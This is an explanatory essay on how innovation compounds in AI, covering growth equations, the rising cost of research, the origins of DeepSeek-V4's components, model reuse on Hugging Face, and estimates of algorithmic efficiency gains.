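New components, counted as new codes, appeared about as fast as patents until around 1870 and then slowed sharply. About 150,000 codes had appeared by the late 19th century, and only about 11,000 have appeared since. The office granted millions of patents in that later period, and each code can be new in only one patent, so on these rounded figures well under 1% of later patents introduced a new component. Backdating may exaggerate the slowdown, because examiners who recognise a technology late can assign its code to a much older patent.

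This is good evidence that invention is cumulative, but it shows little about whether invention speeds up. Each patent has only one set of codes, so the number of new combinations per patent can never exceed one, even during an explosion. An explosion would have to show up in the number of patents, which depends on how many people are inventing and on patent law. The share of patents based on a new combination also may not have stayed constant at 60%. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which it rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

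Science may use up combinations faster than it adds components. Petersen (2022), in *Evolution of biomedical innovation quantified via billions of distinct article-level MeSH keyword combinations*, similarly counted combinations of the subject terms that librarians assign to biomedical articles, using about 25 million articles. New terms kept appearing, but researchers also linked more and more of the existing ones, so the network of terms became denser. For patents, Youn and colleagues instead found a widening gap between the possible combinations and the ones inventors had used. However, they let combinations grow larger over time, which inflates the number of possible ones, whereas Petersen counted only sets of two, three and four terms.

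Untried combinations are also risky. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that Lee Fleming's 2001 study of patents found inventions with unfamiliar components or combinations to be less useful on average but more variable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar combination always scores 5 for usefulness, while an unfamiliar one scores 30 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The unfamiliar combinations average only 3, but a field that tries twenty of them and keeps the best will probably find a 30, which familiar combinations would never produce. An inventor who can make only one attempt has good reason to choose a familiar combination, even if the field would gain from more risk-taking.

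### The growth equation and its three cases

Charles Jones proposed a simpler equation in 1995 that skips the combinations and asks how the total stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With simpler letters, it is:

Ȧ = Lᵐ × Aⁿ

Here Ȧ is the number of new ideas a year, L is research effort and A is the existing stock of ideas. The exponent m measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas if m is 1, but raises it by only 41% if m is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

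The exponent n is an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when the stock grows by 1% and research effort stays the same. Dividing both sides by A gives the stock's growth rate, Lᵐ × Aⁿ⁻¹. As the stock grows with fixed effort, this rate falls if n is below one, stays constant if n is one, and rises if n is above one. The table assumes that 100 ideas yield 10 new ones a year, and shows the yearly flow once the stock has doubled to 200 with the same researchers.

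| Elasticity (n) | New ideas a year at 200 | Growth rate at 200 (10% at 100) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1% |

Below one, growth slows unless research effort increases. At exactly one, growth holds steady, but there is no particular reason to expect such a precise balance. Above one, the growth rate keeps rising by itself (self-sustaining acceleration).

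At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the stock of ideas lets the same number of researchers find 41% more ideas a year. The stock's growth rate still falls from 10% to 7.1%, because the stock has doubled while the number of new ideas a year has risen by only 41%. Restoring the 10% rate would take 41% more researchers, even if adding them made none of them less productive.

In the example with pairs of ideas, if researchers can test every pair and the success rate stays constant, doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of new ones, an elasticity of about 2. If the success rate halves with each doubling, the elasticity is about 1, and if it falls to a quarter, the elasticity is about 0. The explosive theories and the cautious ones therefore disagree largely about the size of this elasticity. It needn't stay constant, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so a field could have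 a period of self-sustaining acceleration and then slow down.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity "well below 1" in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They also cite estimates that it is below 1 for software and AI algorithms, unless AI does part of the research. Their evidence for the traditional industries comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which studied computer chips, crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

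The best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and his co-authors found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, each researcher's contribution to it had fallen to less than one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Over roughly 20 doublings, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the elasticity is about 0.8, and its small shortfall from one compounded over those doublings into the 18-fold increase.

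Chips therefore compounded for decades while research on them kept getting less productive, with the extra researchers making up the difference.

Jason Crawford replies in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that areas of innovation do slow down, but people keep discovering new ones. This is a fair criticism of studies that follow a single technology, since a study of candles would have missed the light bulb. It is a weaker criticism of the figures for the whole economy, which include the new areas and also show research productivity falling.

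The economist Benjamin Jones, a different Jones from the one behind the growth equation, suggested that one reason for the decline is the "burden of knowledge". Newcomers have to learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it, so they train for longer or specialise more narrowly, and then need larger teams to cover the same ground. In a 2009 paper he found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. If extra training delays the start of a career from 25 to 30 and people retire at 65, they lose an eighth of their working years.

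Accumulation itself creates this burden. Petersen points out that a researcher who adds one concept to a field with N concepts creates almost N new pairs for somebody to consider. The combinatorial explosion comes from these same pairs, so they can be an opportunity or extra work, depending on how easily people can check them.

### Would AI make distant combinations easier?

AI could lighten this burden by giving researchers access to knowledge outside their own specialty. Bazzichi and colleagues built a mathematical model of how companies would respond. Each company chooses whether to combine closely related ideas or more distant ones. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but a success adds more to knowledge and earns more money. The model assumes that AI, by doing a share of the research tasks, makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones.

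More AI does not necessarily lead to bolder research. In the model, each successful company also gets a monopoly, which lasts only until the next innovation replaces its product. AI helps rivals too, so replacements come faster, and a bold discovery opens up more opportunities for those rivals than a modest one does. If AI doubles the pace of replacement from once every two years to once a year, the average monopoly lasts one year instead of two, and a risky project has half as long to earn a profit.

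With the main set of assumed values, companies try more distant combinations as AI's share of research tasks rises to about 80%, and then move back to safer ones. This shift begins at about 25% with other values that make distant discoveries more rewarding and let more competitors in. If distant discoveries gave rivals no extra opportunities, more AI would never push companies toward safer combinations.

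Knowledge can keep growing faster during the retreat, because smaller steps may come more often. Two innovations a year that each add 10% to knowledge raise it by 21%, while five that each add 5% raise it by about 28%. But with the second set of values, growth peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks and then declines. Bazzichi and colleagues also show that if each innovation multiplies knowledge by less than about 2.7, companies take less risk than would be best for society, because they don't count the benefit of later discoveries that their work makes possible.

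The percentages come from values chosen to illustrate the model, so they aren't forecasts. The model also takes AI's share of research as given, and new knowledge never makes the AI better. The model can therefore show how AI might change which ideas companies pursue, but not how AI might speed up its own development.

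## What does new AI work keep from earlier work, and what does it discard?

Patent codes show only roughly which technologies an inventor reused. Some AI developers publish enough detail for outsiders to trace where each part of a model came from. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its V4 language models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), cites earlier work for most parts of the larger model, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

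### The parts of one model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V4-Pro converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through 61 layers and predicts the next token. It is a Transformer, and eight of its main ingredients have these origins:

| Ingredient | What it does | Original use | In V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Finds how each weight should change | Tracking rounding errors in long calculations, 1970 | Kept |
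| Tokenisation by byte pairs | Splits text into common fragments | Compressing files, 1994 | Kept from V3, with a few extra tokens |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to a few of many small networks | Recognising spoken vowels, 1991 | Kept, with small changes |
| Attention | Lets each token draw on relevant earlier ones | Translation, 2014 | Kept in a compressed form |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | Image recognition, 2015 | Widened |
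| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Image recognition, 2015 | Kept in a cheaper version from 2019 |
| Optimiser (Muon) | Decides how far to move each weight | Speed contests for training small networks, 2024 | Replaces an older optimiser in most of the network |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Tries several answers and makes the better ones more likely | Mathematics problems, 2024 | Kept for one stage of training |

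Six of these ideas are older than the Transformer. DeepSeek also borrowed from competitors. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had adapted Muon for large language models in 2025, and DeepSeek credits OpenAI with a way of limiting extreme values that helped keep its training stable.

DeepSeek had to modify many of the parts it borrowed. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input, so the original signal can travel through a very deep network. Later researchers widened this path into several parallel streams that mix at every layer, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If mixing enlarged the signal by 10% per layer, 61 layers would enlarge it about 335-fold (1.1⁶¹). DeepSeek therefore restricts the mixing to a kind of averaging that cannot enlarge the signal. It computes this averaging with a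 procedure that two mathematicians published in 1967.

Attention takes more computation in long texts because each token can draw on every earlier one. At the millionth token, ordinary attention would use about a million stored entries. Some of V4-Pro's layers merge every four entries into one, leaving about 250,000, and use only the 1,024 with the highest relevance scores. Other layers merge every 128 into one, leaving about 7,800, and use them all. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much calculation per token as the earlier V3.2. The relevance score uses the ReLU, the same cut-off as AlexNet's neurons.

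New parts can also conflict with old ones. The previous optimiser adjusted each weight separately, so DeepSeek's software could split a layer's weights across many chips. Muon needs a whole block of weights at once, so DeepSeek had to write a new scheme for dividing the work. The model clearly builds on earlier work, but each new combination of parts took engineering effort. Finding out how much each part contributes requires experiments, not just a list of where the parts came from.

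### How researchers reuse each other's work

Researchers can try new designs quickly because software does the calculus. Training with backpropagation requires calculating how the error changes with each weight, and people once derived the formulas for this by hand for every new design. With automatic differentiation, a programmer writes only the forward calculation. The software records each step, then works backwards through the record and multiplies the effects of the steps together.

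Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5. It multiplies an input of 2 by this weight to give 1. The right answer is 3, and the error is the squared difference, 4. A tiny increase in the output changes the error by −4 times that amount, and a tiny increase in the weight changes the output by twice that amount. So a tiny increase in the weight changes the error by −4 × 2 = −8 times that amount. Raising the weight to 0.51 should cut the error by about 0.08, and the error falls to about 3.92.

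Free packages such as PyTorch work out the backward calculation used in training for any design built from standard operations. DeepSeek extended one of PyTorch's tools so that its engineers could save memory by marking which intermediate results to delete and recalculate later, without writing the backward calculation themselves. It then published some of its own code for other laboratories to download, including a program that runs mixture-of-experts layers 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives.

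Researchers also reuse shared tests and build on them. Before its models' final training, DeepSeek compared them on 24 public benchmarks, the oldest from 2017. Four of these are versions of MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects: the original, a corrected version, a harder one and a translated one. V4-Pro scored 90.1% on the original and 73.5% on the harder version, which leaves more room to tell future models apart.

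Pretrained weights save far more work. A developer who wants a model for legal contracts can download V4-Pro and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small specialised dataset. V4-Pro's main training run covered 33 trillion tokens, 3.3 million times as many as the developer would use in fine-tuning it on ten million tokens of contracts. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models online, offers a free library for downloading, fine-tuning and evaluating them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that the company's site had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023.

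In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. The "teacher" model's outputs are much more informative than ordinary training text, which shows only which token came next. The teacher gives a probability for every possible token, perhaps 60% for "car", 30% for "truck" and almost nothing for "carrot". DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single model write its own answers and used the specialists' probabilities to correct them. This replaced a stage in which the previous model was trained in all these areas together through reinforcement learning.

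However, DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch rather than starting from V3's weights, the most expensive product of the previous generation. It kept V3's tokeniser and much of its software, and expanded V3's training data into a larger collection.

### Family trees of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the links that developers had logged. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite's direct descendants are five fine-tuned models and 13 compressed copies, and only two of these 18 have descendants of their own.

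To see how much models inherit, Laufer and colleagues compared tags that describe each model's licence, languages, task and other features. Models in the same family had more in common than models picked at random, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. Developers seem to be changing models in the same ways, since random changes would have left each model closer to its parent than to its sibling.

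Fine-tuned models list fewer languages than their parents and shift towards English. The documents describing derived models are about half as long as those for their parents. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one, and sometimes apparently in violation of the original terms.

The ten largest model families grew quickly at first and then levelled off. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models that went through more general training for 16%, and models with two or more rounds of changes for 7%. So people often build on base models, but less often on models derived from them. Laufer and colleagues could count only logged links between models, and tags don't record whether a descendant works better than its parent, so their trees are good evidence of reuse but don't show much about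 improvement.

### Does sharing explain the field's speed?

The statistician David Donoho thinks AI innovation compounds. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for the combination of sharing data, sharing code and competing on tasks with an agreed score. Other researchers can then rerun a published result, change one thing and see at once whether the score improves. Donoho credits data scientists in many disciplines for these practices and considers talk of an "AI singularity" premature.

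This helps explain how vision research could switch to neural networks within two years. If Donoho is right, other sciences that adopt the same habits should speed up too, whether or not they use neural networks.

But sharing code gives a field one large gain in speed and then almost none, unless researchers also get faster at improving on each other's results. Suppose they take 13 weeks to reproduce a rival's result and another 13 to improve on it, which allows two rounds a year. If shared code cuts the first step to one week, they can complete about 3.7 rounds a year, and eliminating that step entirely would raise the number only to four.

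### Work that the field dropped

Much of what AI researchers once built has no obvious descendant in V4-Pro. In the 1970s and 1980s they wrote expert systems, programs of if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. MYCIN, at Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. A neural network cannot take in such rules directly, so they became useless when researchers changed methods. In computer vision, SIFT, a formula from 1999, described a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. Researchers stopped needing it once networks learned their own filters.

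Machine translation replaced its main method twice. *First Tragedy, then Parse* recalls a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google presented a statistical system that relied on an enormous table of phrases and was trained on well over a trillion words. Other researchers spent years adding grammar and meaning to such systems, and Google tested the promising methods at full scale, but its own system still used a phrase table when neural networks replaced it.

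Many of those networks were LSTMs, a 1997 design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory after each one. The Transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits parallel chips much better. When it replaced the LSTM, most refinements of the LSTM went out of use too.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the same pattern has recurred throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that uses more computing power overtakes their approach. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The pattern repeated in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games they played against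 themselves.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". Suppose expert knowledge improves a method as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would. A rival method whose computing power doubles every two years would catch up in less than seven years. The expert method could keep its lead only if it gained as much from extra computing power, and Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends to prevent this.

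The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that people had only moved their knowledge elsewhere. Convolutional networks work well on images because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also design the rest of the network, choose the training procedure, and put knowledge into the labels on the training images. Brooks thinks a fair comparison should count all this work as well as the cost of the computing.

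Later work reduced the need for convolution, which Sutton had named as one of the few ideas that modern networks still used. In 2020, Google researchers trained a Transformer on images, giving it very little built-in knowledge of how pictures work. With about a million training images it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million it did better. Convolution had been a substitute for data, as Sutton's argument would predict.

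Brooks is more convincing about the ingenuity. V4-Pro's designers gave each layer 384 specialised networks, had six of them handle each token, and chose how heavily to compress the attention. These choices contain no knowledge of grammar or chess. They help the model use its chips well, which fits Sutton's advice, but people still had to find them.

*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) disputes a popular reading of Sutton, that scale is all AI needs. DeepSeek's tests support this objection. The smaller V4 model has 284 billion weights and V3.2 has 671 billion, but with a better design and better data, the V4 model scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks before the two models' final training.

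Built-in knowledge also remains useful where experience is hard to gather. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) describes Leslie Kaelbling's view that robots need suitable built-in assumptions to learn from few examples. A robot that needed a million one-minute attempts to learn to open a door would take almost two years. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson but adds that specialised systems can be useful even if expert knowledge isn't. A network can specialise in one task without anybody writing down how to do it.

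### What the dropped work left behind

AI researchers often discard a method but keep the data and tests developed for it. Researchers in statistical translation collected Europarl, a set of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, and relied on BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. When Google's researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, they trained it to translate using text that included Europarl, and measured the results with BLEU.

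Parts of a dropped method can also survive. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, to help these networks translate long sentences. The Transformer kept attention but removed the recurrent network. The LSTM's memory, which adds new information to old instead of overwriting it, also inspired a 2015 design closely related to residual connections. Logical rules still had a use in V4's development, where DeepSeek used Z3, a 2008 program that proves logical statements, to check the arithmetic in its chip software.

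Failures can be useful too, if people draw the right conclusion from them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* observes that language researchers now know in advance that many methods based on grammar won't help at large scale, so they needn't repeat the experiments. The wrong conclusion can hold a field back, as it did with deep networks before 2012.

The building-block account therefore fits general methods, software, data and tests much better than it fits expert knowledge of particular tasks. It also makes the history look more orderly than it was, because anyone who traces the parts of a successful model will find only the work that survived.

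### Secrecy and the lag of open models

Researchers can reuse earlier work only if they can learn how it was done. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design, training data and methods, while DeepSeek described V4 in detail. Laboratories that keep their methods secret can still learn from DeepSeek's report, but DeepSeek may have to rediscover their techniques.

The time open-weight models take to catch up indirectly measures how much this matters. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. The difference in points is similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. DeepSeek judged from reasoning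 tests that its V4-Pro model was about three to six months behind.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September.

A short lag can also hide a large gap in ability, because it measures only how long ago a closed model reached the same level, not how much closed models have improved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June, using a different combined index. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

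These figures show that secrecy hasn't kept a given level of ability exclusive for long, but not how the followers caught up. They may have used published research, found the same techniques independently, trained on the outputs of closed models or bought more computing power. Laboratories can also use models internally before releasing them, in which case the real lag is longer.

We also can't tell from the lag whether secrecy slows the whole field. Suppose five companies each discover a different useful technique every three months. Each company gains five new techniques in that time if they all publish, but only one if they don't. Open developers could be four months behind in both cases, even though the companies they follow would have far fewer techniques to combine if they kept them secret.

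## Do separate improvements multiply when they are combined?

A company gains far more from combining techniques if their effects multiply. Suppose five techniques each halve the compute needed to train a model. If the savings multiply, a company using all five needs one thirty-second as much compute. If all five fix the same problem, the company still needs about half as much, little less than it would with one technique.

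The difference also matters for compounding, which requires each gain to multiply the ones before it. People who compare AI advances to building blocks are usually thinking of gains that multiply.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain level of performance and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the new method has a gain of 3. If another method has a gain of 2 when tested alone, and the two gains multiply, a developer using both methods needs 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixth of the original amount.

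For language models, the result is often a loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. At a loss of 5.3, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss always remains.

The most direct way to measure a gain is to train both the old and new versions. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute with 2019 methods than with 2012 methods.

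### The 22,000-fold estimate

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results instead. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, along with each model's number of weights (N) and amount of training data (D). They then fitted a formula in which the loss falls as both of these grow:

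loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The formula accounts for better methods by treating each year's weights and data as worth a fixed percentage more than the previous year's. The percentage that best fits the results is the estimated rate of progress.

On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, the compute needed halved a little over 14 times, a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, because none of their data directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. To observe one, somebody would have had to use an enormous amount of compute on an early design.

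The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If good methods let companies use less data, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

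Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent on data is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress requires dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. Dividing the whole yearly rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, since the ninth root of 22,000 is about 3. But Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

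Other estimates of the yearly gain are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how quickly later models matched earlier ones using less compute. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

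| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Measure of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Loss on standard texts |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Combined benchmark scores |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up on a capability score |

These differences grow over time. Over nine years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to a total gain of about 20,000 times, a sixfold gain to about 10 million times and a 20-fold gain to about 500 billion times.

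Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 study deliberately left out post-training, the further training after the main run, while benchmark scores include some of its effects. Scores also rise if developers train their models specifically for the tests. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, distorts the comparison too, because the smaller model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the larger one.

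Catch-up estimates can also depend on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth as much training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Epoch AI guesses that the gain, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. At tenfold, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply almost a million-fold gain, which Epoch AI finds hard to explain by changes in design alone.

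### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They built a small Transformer of 3.6 million weights from modern parts and ran ablations, which remove or replace one component to measure its contribution. They tuned the training step size for each version, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

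| Newer choice | What it replaces | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's calculation | Normalising afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | The 2017 Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a rule for what neurons pass on | GeLU, an older rule | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | The standard form | 1.09 |
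| Newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Next, they replaced several parts of the modern Transformer at once to recreate something like the 2017 version. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern Transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the recreated one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times, or about 3.0 doublings in efficiency instead of 4.4.

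The size of the shortfall depends on the method of calculation. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted through many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. But for the LSTM comparison, individual runs give 5.9, which is even further below 21.7 than the estimate from fitted curves.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might work much worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Comparing the two engines in a modern car would therefore overstate how much better the modern engine is.

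Suppose a model with two new parts needs 100 units of compute, a model with the two old parts needs 200, and a model with one of each needs 180. Putting either old part back into the new model raises compute from 100 to 180, so each new part appears to cut compute by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 3.24, but replacing both old parts cuts compute only by a factor of 2. The product is too high because much of each apparent gain came from old and new parts working poorly together.

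Two improvements can also overlap because they do the same job. If unstable training wastes half of a run, and either of two techniques prevents this, adding either one to the old model gives a gain of 2. Adding both still gives a gain of only 2, so multiplying the separate gains would overstate the combined gain. Measuring the gains by ablation would understate it, because removing either technique from the finished model makes no difference while the other still works.

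Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar test that also varied the training data. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

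Per year, these are gains of 1.51 and 1.24, which should multiply to 1.87. Moving to the newest recipe and dataset together gave only 1.57. Over six years, that is about 15-fold instead of 44-fold. Patel and Han nevertheless consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores across 49 combinations. These findings are compatible, since a rule that fits most combinations can still overpredict the result for the newest recipe and dataset.

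### Gains that grow with compute

A gain of 7.9 leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues add estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisation, which raise the total to about 76, still about 290 times too small. They propose that the missing gains come from scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute and, in the main cases here, grows with it.

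To test this, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9, the part that no model could remove, from each loss and fitted a curve to the rest. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 19% for the modern Transformer but only about 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM therefore needs more and more extra compute to match the Transformer's loss.

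The Transformer's gain is 7.9 at a total loss of 5.3, as in the stacking test, and 29 at a loss of 4.4. It roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, reaching about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The early and modern Transformers improved with size at nearly the same rate, so the newer parts from the ablations give about the same gain at any size in this range.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model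 called Chinchilla this way. The older rule is nearly as efficient in small runs but becomes increasingly wasteful in very large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer following Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 |
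| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 3,360 | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for about 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate might explain the gap.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade of Moore's Law. On these figures, a developer with a small budget would have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

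Given these results, most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain may come from developers using one invention, the Transformer, in ever larger training runs, rather than from many inventions multiplying together. The smaller improvements partly reduced each other's benefits. The Transformer and additional compute made each other more valuable, but growth of this kind continues only while developers keep buying compute.

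### Compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes nothing else. If the first needs 100 times less compute than an LSTM would, the next might need 163 times less and the one after that 266 times less. Measured against LSTMs, the developer's methods seem to improve by 63% a year.

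The same models could instead be compared with a dense Transformer, which uses all its weights for every token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture of experts halves the compute a dense Transformer needs, whatever its size. The gain then stays at a factor of 2 every year, so this comparison shows no improvement in method over time. A chart of efficiency relative to an old design can therefore keep rising exponentially after people stop inventing new methods.

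The 0% figure depends on assuming that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so they disagree about its size. If the gain does grow, the models would appear to improve against dense Transformers too, and scale-dependent changes would explain even more of past progress.

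### How far the experiments reach

The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million weights, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 55,000 times as many. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the study extrapolated its results five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and that whether gains grow with scale might change over that range.

Small errors become large over that distance. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves still matching the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that restriction, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total in all these cases, so that conclusion is more certain than the figure of 3,360.

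Kaplan's rule shows the risk of this kind of extrapolation, since later researchers traced its error partly to the small models in the original experiments. LSTMs may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that more careful tuning could narrow the gap. They also calculated the gain from Chinchilla's rule using published formulas, and often don't know which rule developers followed.

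They also ran no experiments on data and left out reasoning models, which do more computation before answering. They cite an estimate that reasoning methods give about a tenfold gain, though the models cost much more to run. Epoch AI thinks data improvements explain recent progress better than scale-dependent methods do, because capabilities rose during a year when training compute grew little.

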